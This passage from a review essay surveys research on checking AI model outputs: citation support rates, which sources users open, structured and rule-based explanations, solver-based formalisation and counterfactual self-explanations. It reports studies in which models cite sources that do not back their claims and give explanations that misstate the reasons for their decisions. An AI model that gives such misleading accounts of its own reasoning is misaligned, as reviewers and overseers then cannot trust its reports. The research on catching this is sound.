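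Letting the models search more made their citations less likely to support their claims. Onweller and colleagues reran two of the models with limits of 2 to 150 tool calls (steps such as running a search). Support for GPT-5.4's claims fell from 79% with 2 calls to 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. Links still worked and pages were on topic in over 92% of cases at every limit, so a reviewer who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline.

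Several features of the test may have made support look worse than it was. The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. If a passage ended with a single citation, the software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it, even though the model might have meant it only for the last one. When the judge assessed the topic, it saw only 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words. It is unclear from the paper whether the same limit applied when it assessed support. If it did, the judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came later in a long document.

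Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. An unsupported claim may still be true. The decline with more searching is harder to attribute to judging errors, because the same rules applied at every search limit, although longer reports with fewer citations per sentence would also have scored worse.

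Human judges have also found that many cited sources don't support the model's answers. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors who treat skin disease whether each source that CORA cited contained enough information to support its answer. The doctors judged that 60.6% of the sources did, and that 80.2% of the questions had at least one supportive source. Their task was easier than most reviewers' because they saw the text of each source with the relevant sentences highlighted. However, CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an open model much weaker than the best current ones.

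Exact quotations make it easier to see when a source doesn't support a claim. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, including some newer than those in Onweller's study, on 222 questions about clinical guidelines. Eleven attached genuine quotations to more than 90% of their claims, but the quotations fully supported only 13% to 78% of claims, depending on the model. A language model again judged the support, and it agreed closely with two human readers on a sample of 70 claims.

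Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For instance, it advised telling a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation contained the recommendation to tell her about the aspirin and the dose, but not when to start.

In most of these failures, the quotation supported part of the claim but left out a detail, which was often in the guideline. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had often quoted too little rather than made something up, but a reviewer who sees only the quotation cannot tell which happened without opening the guideline. Results would probably be worse on doctors' real questions, because Zhang and colleagues generated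 their questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines always contained an answer.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the stage at which citation errors arise in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some AI agents read pages, others turn the results into notes, and a lead agent writes the report. Agents that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third system, an agent that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62.0%. The mistakes included missing or incomplete citations as well as invented content. The systems used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Onweller's finding that support falls as a model gathers more material. It also suggests that a reviewer with little time should start with the sentences that combine several sources.

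People misreport sources as well. A 2017 review by Mogull, summarised in *sciwrite-lint* (2026), pooled 15 studies of scholarly papers and found errors in 14.5% of citations. In most of these, the cited work did not support the statement, contradicted it or was unrelated to it. Researchers used different rules to count human and model errors, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, a reviewer used to human work has reason to expect more bad citations from a model.

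### Evidence that the model left out

A lawyer who opens every cited case still won't find a relevant case that the model missed. Citation precision and recall do not detect such omissions either, because they count only the claims and sources that appear in the answer.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the model should have cited. Chaganti built such lists from 63 published papers. The model had to answer each paper's research question, and the list consisted of the works cited in that paper. The model could search a collection that contained all of these works, but it cited only about 40% of them. Longer extracts from each source improved support for the claims the model made but did not raise this figure. Most of the omissions occurred during retrieval, before the model had written anything. These results measure how incomplete the citations were, and only indirectly how often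 the model missed contrary evidence, because an uncited paper does not necessarily contradict the answer.

In law, the missing evidence may be a later decision that overturned the cited one. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on overturned decisions when writing legal briefs. A citator can reveal this but cannot identify a strong argument that the model failed to make, which Hicks says takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

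Answers from specialised tools still need such checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Hallucination-Free?*, which found that legal research tools with access to real cases still gave false or unsupported information at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Who opens the sources?

People can catch most of these errors only by opening the source, and members of the public rarely do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary, and people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the true rate may be slightly higher. People clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits to pages with a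 summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Many of these searches probably concerned matters too trivial to check.

People also open few sources when they are asked to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without being told to look at the sources. The students clicked on at most about 12% of a chatbot's sources and hovered over at most about 22% to see a preview, both for ChatGPT. They were still satisfied with most of the answers. The study was small, and the students had nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer.

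Doctors and lawyers have a duty to check, so these rates may not apply to them. The closest usage data are on researchers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses the logs of an AI assistant for scientific work. Users clicked on a link in at least 15% of the reports from its paper-finding tool. For its written answers to scientific questions, the average click rate was 5.5% for answers that a language model had rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it had rated as low quality. These rates are low for a tool meant to lead people to papers, though users may have already known some of the papers or opened them elsewhere.

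Some researchers also admit to not checking sources. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who use AI said they cite papers it suggests without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly. Researchers have good reason to check, since 31 of the 75 AI users said they come across invented citations often or very often. The survey was small, and people may understate habits that embarrass them.

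Doctors can check a model's answer without opening the sources it cites, and click rates don't count this kind of checking. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, the trainees most often said that they compared the model's answer with guidelines and other established references. Checking the model's own sources was less common. Comparing the answer with a guideline the doctor chose can also reveal evidence that the model left out.

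Some doctors rely much more on their own judgment. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch family doctors said they checked references, but also reread the answer, asked the model further questions and went by gut feeling. Such impressions may not reflect how good the citations are. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found that physicians' satisfaction with answers to difficult medical questions did not correlate with the quality of the citations.

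None of these studies logged how often doctors or lawyers open a source before they act on a model's advice in a real case. The court records do show that some lawyers fail to check sources despite a professional duty to do so. More than 800 of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve licensed lawyers, many of whom could have found the problem by looking up the case they were about to cite.

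## Can rules and formal logic make a model's reasoning checkable?

A lawyer who has looked up every case a model cites still has to judge whether the model's conclusion follows from them. A rule-based explanation lets her separately check the rule, the facts, and the reasoning that connects them to the answer. In stricter methods, a computer checks the reasoning, so people only have to check the rule and the facts.

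### Reasons laid out like a legal argument

The least strict method is prose in a fixed order. American law students learn the order CREAC (conclusion, rule, explanation, analysis, conclusion), and the US military uses BLUF, or "bottom line up front". The conclusion-first format that Qian and colleagues tested, the Structured Explainability Framework, borrows from both. The model has to write four parts under fixed headings:

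1. An "answer preview", which is yes or no.
2. Two or three "key facts" from the material in front of it.
3. An "analysis" of how each fact supports the answer, in the terms of the field.
4. A "conclusion" that repeats the answer and sums up the evidence.

None of these headings is for the rule, which comes second in CREAC, so a model can follow the format perfectly and still leave the reviewer to guess which rule it applied.

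Software then scores each explanation from 0 to 1 on six metrics:

| Metric | What earns full marks |
|---|---|
| Answer first/last | The answer appears in both the first and the last 200 characters |
| Answer clarity | The text contains a phrase such as "the answer is: yes" |
| Conclusion isolation | The conclusion has its own heading |
| Domain terminology | The text uses at least five terms from a list for the field |
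| Conclusion–evidence alignment | Phrases such as "based on" appear at least three times, along with some sign of analysis |
| Fact specificity | The text has several numbers, quotations or numbered points, and few vague words |

All six metrics measure patterns in the text, so an explanation can score well and still contain false statements, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The mistaken loan refusal could get close to full marks.

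Across 90,608 outputs, every metric correlated modestly with correct answers (r = 0.20 to 0.42). Part of this link may come from how the researchers marked answers. When they removed the instructions about presentation, average accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points to 51.0%, and on one financial task it fell to 35.1%, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is probably because many outputs no longer contained an answer that the marking software could find, rather than because the models became that bad at the task.

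One of the four tasks required the models to apply a legal rule directly to facts, by deciding whether evidence was hearsay under a US rule of evidence. They got 54.5% of these questions right in the new format and 49.5% when they gave a bare answer. The format made their reasoning easier to read, but their accuracy on this task was still close to chance.

### Rules fitted to a model's behaviour

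Another approach infers a rule from the model's behavior instead of asking the model for one. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced a well-known method of this kind, Anchors, in 2018. It starts from a single decision and looks for a short if-then rule that covers the case and nearly always predicts the model's answer. The software repeatedly alters the parts of the input that the rule doesn't specify, reruns the model, and adds conditions to the rule until the answer rarely changes.

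The coverage of such a rule is the share of all cases that meet its conditions. Its precision is the share of those cases in which the model gives the answer the rule predicts.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, and the rule is "if the applicant has missed a payment and has been in their job less than a year, the model refuses". If 80 applications meet both conditions and the model refuses 76 of them, the rule has 8% coverage and 95% precision. Without the condition about the job, the rule might match 200 applications, of which the model refuses 150. Coverage would rise to 20%, but precision would fall to 75%. Anchors sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and looks for the rule that meets it with the widest coverage.

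High precision means the rule describes the model well, even if the model is wrong. Suppose a model always compares debts with take-home pay when the policy requires gross pay. The rule "the model refuses when debts exceed 40% of take-home pay" would have 100% precision. A manager who read it could see that the model was misapplying the policy to every application, which would be hard to learn from one case. But the rule would give a loan officer no reason to think a particular refusal was right.

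Fitted rules are also harder to define for language models than for the simpler programs that Anchors was built to explain. For a loan model that takes ten numbers, the obvious similar cases are those in which some of the numbers differ. It is less clear what counts as similar when the input is a medical record of several pages, and a rule's precision and coverage both depend on that choice.

### Having a solver derive the answer

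A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. It needs those statements in a formal language because, as *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) explains, everyday language is too ambiguous for automated reasoning tools. A language model can do the translation, which researchers call autoformalization. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the whole procedure into three steps, each with a different guarantee:

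| Step | What carries it out | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Formalise: translate the question into logic | Language model | None about meaning, though software can check that the formulas are grammatical |
| Decide: work out what follows | Solver | The verdict follows from the formulas |
| Narrate: report the verdict in words | Language model | None |

To find out whether a policy requires refusal, the software gives the solver the policy, the facts of the case and the statement "the lender does not refuse". If all three cannot be true together, the policy requires refusal. The solver can also return a certificate, which serves the same purpose as the route through the maze. A separate program can check the certificate, so nobody has to trust the solver.

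The narration step is the easiest to repair. Huang and Deng show that ordinary software can compute the conclusion from the verdict and substitute it for whatever the model wrote, much as software fills in the figures in SymGen.

Researchers have begun to build such systems for written policies. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) extracts rules from policy documents and translates them into SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers. *interwhen* (2026) gives the example of a retailer whose policy is to refund cancelled orders only to the original source of payment. A language model first writes a formal specification of the rule in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It then writes a program that tests whether a refund complies, with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof does not cover the first step, in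 which the model interprets the retailer's wording.

In any system of this kind, a valid derivation can start from a mistranslated rule or a wrong fact, such as take-home pay in place of gross pay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that if a formal policy omits a required condition, enforcing it cannot recover what its author meant.

### "Within the last two years"

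Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has missed a debt payment "within the last two years". An applicant missed a payment on 10 March 2024. She applied for a loan on 2 March 2026, and the lender decided on 20 March 2026. The policy doesn't specify which of the two later dates to count back from, but a formula has to use one of them.

| Two years before | Start of the period | Is the missed payment in it? | Solver's verdict |
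|---|---|---|---|
| The application | 2 March 2024 | Yes | The rule requires refusal |
| The decision | 20 March 2024 | No | The rule does not require refusal |

Both derivations are valid, so a checker would accept the certificate for either. If the loan officer sees only "refuse: missed payment within the last two years", with a note that a solver has verified the result, she can't tell that the model chose between two readings. She could spot the choice if the explanation included the phrase "within the two years before the application", but only the lender can say which reading it intended.

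*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula. A better translator would not fix this, though it could flag the ambiguity for someone to resolve. The choice of reading can also have odd effects. If the lender counts back from the decision date, this applicant benefits from a slow decision, because a decision on 9 March would have led to refusal on both readings.

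Other rules depend on a judgement that a solver cannot make. A policy might excuse a missed payment if the applicant had "a good reason". Somebody has to decide whether an illness or a lost letter counts before the solver can run, and the solver then treats that decision as a fact. The derivation may look rigorous even though its outcome depends almost entirely on that decision.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* suggests checking, before anyone uses a translated policy, that at least one formal rule represents each requirement in the text and that the text justifies each formal rule. If either check fails, the translation may be wrong or the policy may be ambiguous. Both checks could miss the problem with "the last two years", because both formulas represent the requirement and the text arguably justifies both.

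These checks take skill and time, but a lender needs to do them only once for each version of its policy. Its experts could agree on the formal rules and reuse them for thousands of applications. The loan officer would then only need to check the facts of each case, including any that are judgements. If a model translates the policy afresh for every case, someone has to check each translation, which uses up much of the time saved.

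### How often translations go wrong

Some translation errors, such as a missing bracket, stop the solver from running. Others let it run and return the wrong verdict. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes models that drop the words "for all", invent a premise, or use two names for one thing, such as "like" and "likes". A solver treats the two names as unrelated. If a lender's rule used "missed_payment" and the applicant's file used "late_payment", the rule would never apply, and the solver would report that nothing required refusal.

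The most detailed measurements come from mathematics. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could search for definitions and correct its work when Lean reported an error. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's translations as well formed. Two language models compared each translation with the original, and both approved only 57.7%.

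Three human reviewers examined the 67 well-formed translations that the two models had not approved and, by majority, judged 54 of them wrong. So at least 54 of the 198 translations that Lean accepted, or 27%, differed in meaning from the textbook. Typical errors were omitting a condition, changing the kind of number a statement was about, or making its conclusion stronger or weaker. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed translations, but nearly half of those extra translations failed the comparison with the original.

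Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, approved 21% of its own single-attempt translations but 83% of those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Reviewers then examined 54 rejected translations from the two newer models. They classed only 4 as real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it partly assessed its own work. Some approved translations may also be wrong, since human reviewers rejected about 4% of the approved translations they saw from earlier systems. Still, the best models now seem to make few errors when translating textbook mathematics.

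Policies may be harder to translate than textbook mathematics, which has agreed definitions and far fewer phrases like "the last two years". Results are worse for software, which is also less tidy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article from the verification company Runtime Verification, reports a test in which models wrote formal descriptions of existing programs. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for grammar but about 46% for matching what the programs did. When the testers asked Claude to describe how one database keeps its copies consistent, it gave essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual database. A model could make the same mistake with a lender's policy by writing down the usual rule instead of the lender's own.

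Tolmach and Klaus also show how a mistranslation can make a false claim provable. The original claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. A specialised translation model wrote the claim in Lean but specified that x was a natural number, such as 0, 1 or 2. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in standard logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. The same could happen with a policy if two of its formal rules contradicted each other, since a solver could then derive both refusal and approval. Software can guard against this by first using the solver to check whether the rules and facts can all be true together.

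Published error rates are uncertain because researchers often compare translations with reference answers written by people. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrects the reference answers in two standard datasets and notes that people, like machines, have long found this kind of translation difficult.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

The strictest method is a machine-checked proof, in which a small program called a proof checker confirms every step from the definitions to the conclusion. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are suited to writing such proofs because it does not matter if they make things up. The checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again.

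Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof, people only need to read the statement it proves. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote a proof of 13 million lines. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A mathematician who knows Lean can quickly check that the formal version matches this statement.

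Statements about software take more care to interpret. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project converted these existing tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that the programs would not crash on any input up to a set size, whereas the original tests could try only some inputs. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

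Claude's proofs cover less than the phrase "formally verified" may suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. It covers only crashes and similar failures, so an image-reading library could satisfy it and still display the wrong picture. OpenNET describes a stronger result from the same project, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard. Someone has to check that the formal version of the standard matches the published one before relying on that proof.

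Tolmach and Klaus point out that a proof checker cannot establish whether the formal description matches the real program or whether the statement being proved expresses what people want. Anthropic's project reduced the first problem by working on the compiled code that the processor runs, rather than on a model's description of the program. The second problem remains. A hospital could prove that its dosing software never exceeds the limit in a formal guideline, but the proof would not show that the limit is safe.

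### Testing explanations against exact answers

Researchers can also use formal methods to test how reliable a model's explanations are likely to be. Gross and Spieker (2026) did this in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers* for explanations of decision policies, where a policy is a program's way of choosing actions in a simulated environment. A language model might explain that the program moved left because moving right risked a fall.

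Gross and Spieker used seven small environments, including a slippery grid with holes, a river-crossing puzzle and the control of a dam. In each, a program called a model checker examined every possible situation and computed the exact chance of success after each action. They asked three open models questions such as which action was best, which was worst, and whether success was still possible, and compared the answers with the exact results. Qwen3.5 got 85% right, Gemma 4 31B got 70%, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B got 43%, which was below the 51% scored by random answers.

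Scores differed greatly between environments, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river crossing and 98% on a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, both famous enough to appear many times in its training data. It scored only 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%. A reviewer who had seen it explain familiar problems well could easily trust it too much on an unfamiliar one.

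In this test, the models gave short answers in a fixed format about the facts an explanation would rely on, but they did not write any explanations. Gross and Spieker reason that a model that gets these facts wrong cannot give accurate explanations. That seems correct, but a model could get all the facts right and still explain a decision badly. They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same models where no exact answers exist. Seven small simulations are weak evidence for that, especially since the results varied so much between them.

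### Can people check the rules?

Few of these sources include user studies, and those studies mostly don't measure whether reviewers catch wrong answers. In the original study of Anchors, people who saw the fitted rules predicted a model's answers to new cases more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw other explanations or none. However, a person can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is right. In *Vichara* (2026), three practising Indian advocates rated 100 structured explanations of predicted appeal judgments for qualities such as clarity and usefulness. These ratings show what lawyers like to read, but a clear explanation can support a wrong prediction.

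The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues comes closer, but its explanations were ordinary prose, and no solver had checked them.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a formal statement matches the original. In one audit by Zhang and colleagues, three reviewers separately judged whether Lean translations matched 59 mathematical statements. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations. One disagreement was about whether a property counted as stated when Lean's definitions already implied it. A loan officer or doctor with no training in logic would need the formal rule explained in plain words, and if a language model writes that explanation, it needs checking too.

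## What does a counterfactual explanation let a reviewer test?

A reviewer can test a counterfactual explanation by running the model again, without any training in logic. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, and its explanation is that the prediction would have been no heart disease if the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) had been 110 instead of 150. A doctor can enter the same patient's data with a reading of 110 and see whether the prediction changes.

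If it does, she has learned something about the model, but not whether the patient has heart disease. Like a rule fitted to a model's behaviour, a counterfactual explanation can describe the model accurately even when the model is wrong.

### Validity and minimality

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether counterfactual explanations are valid and minimal. An explanation is valid if the change it describes flips the model's answer, and minimal if no smaller change would flip it.

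Validity alone is easy to achieve. The model could state that it would have predicted no heart disease if the patient had been 30 years old with low blood pressure and low cholesterol. That is probably true, but the doctor can't tell from it which of those facts mattered or how much.

Minimality requires a way to measure the size of a change. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a share of that feature's full range and then takes the average:

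d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the changed case, p is the number of features, and k runs through the features one by one. Identical cases have a distance of 0, and cases at opposite extremes on every feature have a distance of 1. The excess distance is the amount by which a valid explanation overshoots:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x* is the nearest case for which the model gives the other answer.

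Suppose the model receives four features (age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol) and blood pressure ranges from 110 to 180. Suppose also that for this patient the model's answer flips once blood pressure falls to 130, and that no smaller change to the other features would flip it.

| Reading in the explanation | Model's answer when run again | Valid? | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | Heart disease | No | Not defined |
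| 130 | No heart disease | Yes | 0 |
| 110 | No heart disease | Yes | 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.07 |

A doctor who believed the explanation with 140 would wrongly expect a small improvement to change the model's answer. One who believed the explanation with 110 would greatly underestimate the model's sensitivity to blood pressure.

Which change is smallest depends on the distance measure. Under Gower's distance, changing the patient's sex is as large a change as moving blood pressure across its whole range. The formula also doesn't account for whether anyone could make the change, though a doctor might care more about a large change that treatment could achieve than a small change in age.

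### Running the model again

The second run needs a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the original case, the first answer or the explanation. Otherwise the earlier text can influence the new answer. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had seven open models revise school maths problems so that the answer would become a particular number. Gemma 2 27B then gave that number for 6% of its revised problems in a fresh context, but for 85% when the earlier conversation was still there.

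In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem about a parcel's weight so that the answer became 25. It changed the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the right answer 22. Given the revised problem in a fresh context, the model answered 26. The models had to answer without showing their working, so arithmetic mistakes probably explain many of the failures. On other tasks, including the earlier conversation sometimes made the explanations look worse. For yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, Llama 3.3 70B's explanations were valid 90% of the time in a fresh context and 77% with the conversation included.

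One new run may not be enough, because many models choose their words partly at random. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) points out that the method Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used is sound only for models that always give the same answer to the same input. Suppose a model recommends an operation in 70% of runs and advises against it in 30%, and that a change to the record doesn't affect those rates. If the doctor runs each version of the record once, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and she will wrongly conclude that the change mattered.

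Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran each version of a prompt 30 times. One prompt contained code that picks a random number, and Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had apparently misled it.

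An AI agent found this cause by trying different changes, typically 5 to 15 for each puzzling answer, at a cost of about $1 to $2. At that price, software could test important decisions in the same way, without asking the model for an explanation. The reviewer would then see what the model decided after each change, rather than a prediction of what it would decide.

### Too far or not far enough

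Measuring excess distance requires finding the nearest case that flips the model's answer, which requires the model's answer to every possible case. Mayne and colleagues made this feasible by building three small datasets. In the first, models used a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the second, they used a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million. In the third, they used the four features in the example above to predict whether a patient had heart disease. Each dataset contained every combination of its feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases.

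Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, answered every case. The researchers then asked each model to revise each case so that the model's answer would change. In a separate test, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained Gower's distance in the prompt. They could check every explanation by looking up the answer the model had already given for the revised case.

The table gives averages across the seven models. Excess distance counts only the valid explanations.

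| Task | Valid, any change allowed | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change requested | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the change, nearly all the explanations were valid, but most changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually made changes too small to flip their answers. They found a smallest possible change in only 15% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

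The invalid explanations are more dangerous for a reviewer because they look more informative. A statement like "I would have predicted a higher income if this person had been 34 instead of 31" suggests precise knowledge of the model. In this experiment, such statements were wrong about two-thirds of the time or more, and a reviewer could not have told which ones were wrong by reading them.

To find the reason, Mayne and colleagues reworded the prediction question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task. Under every wording, 91.4% of its invalid explanations stayed invalid, so unstable answers were not the main problem in that case. Trouble with the distance formula could explain only some of the failures, because o3 always picked the nearest of four cases when tested on that alone.

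More likely, the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared possible changes but treated the decision as if some other system would make it. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid explanations from 21.4% to only 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues note that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

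These tasks are much simpler than most real decisions. A record with ten features that can each take ten values has 10 billion possible versions, so nobody could try them all to find the smallest change that flips the answer. But a reviewer who cares about only one numeric feature can find roughly where the answer changes by trying a few values between the original and the one in the explanation.

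### Do newer models do better?

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results, though the models it tested are no newer. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were asked to edit film reviews just enough to flip their own verdict on each review's tone. The smallest Llama model succeeded in 4% of cases and the largest in 89%. For the Qwen models, success rose from 12% to 87%. Success also rose with model size on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Overall, it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

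The largest of these models are similar in size and age to some that did badly in the 2025 study, so the difference probably comes from the task. A model can guess that changing "dull" to "engaging" will make a review sound favourable without knowing anything about itself, but common knowledge is not enough to work out the age at which a particular model's income prediction flips.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text survived, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their results still show signs of the same trade-off. When the largest Qwen model had to list the decisive words in a review and change only those, its edits stayed closer to the original (0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.78), but the share that flipped its answer fell from 94% to 83%. The trade-off did not appear in the largest Llama model, which improved on both measures.

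In a broader test of self-prediction on more recent models, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would do things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting themselves in particular. The study does not repeat the 2025 test on current models, but these correlations give little reason to expect that a current model can say which changes to a case would change its answer.

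### Predicting the answer to a related case

Many explanations imply a counterfactual without stating one. If a model attributes a heart disease diagnosis mainly to the patient's age, a reader would expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related cases. It matters most to people who see many decisions by the same model and need to know when the model is likely to make a mistake.

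Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a later study by a partly different team, measured it as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related case that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the related case.
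3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer to the related case.

The normalized simulatability gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250), or about 0.35, which means the explanations removed roughly a third of the prediction errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that explanations made predictions worse.

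The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, with five language models as predictors. Gains ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. The gain was 35% for GPT-5.2 and 28% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend.

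These scores do not depend on whether the first model's answers are right.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But in every family, the outside explanations produced at least 88% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any competent model might have offered for the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict either their own behaviour or each other's.

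An average gain can hide bad individual explanations. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. For the ten models they report, this happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models.

One misleading explanation concerned a car that must either go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, which the stated principle does not explain. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but a reader of the first explanation had no reason to expect the second answer.

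Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of the seven tasks, at 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. For some models, explanations of these dilemmas made predictions worse, with a gain of −30% for Gemma 3 12B. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the related case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in race, sex or age, so concealed bias does not seem to be their usual cause.

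### When people make the predictions

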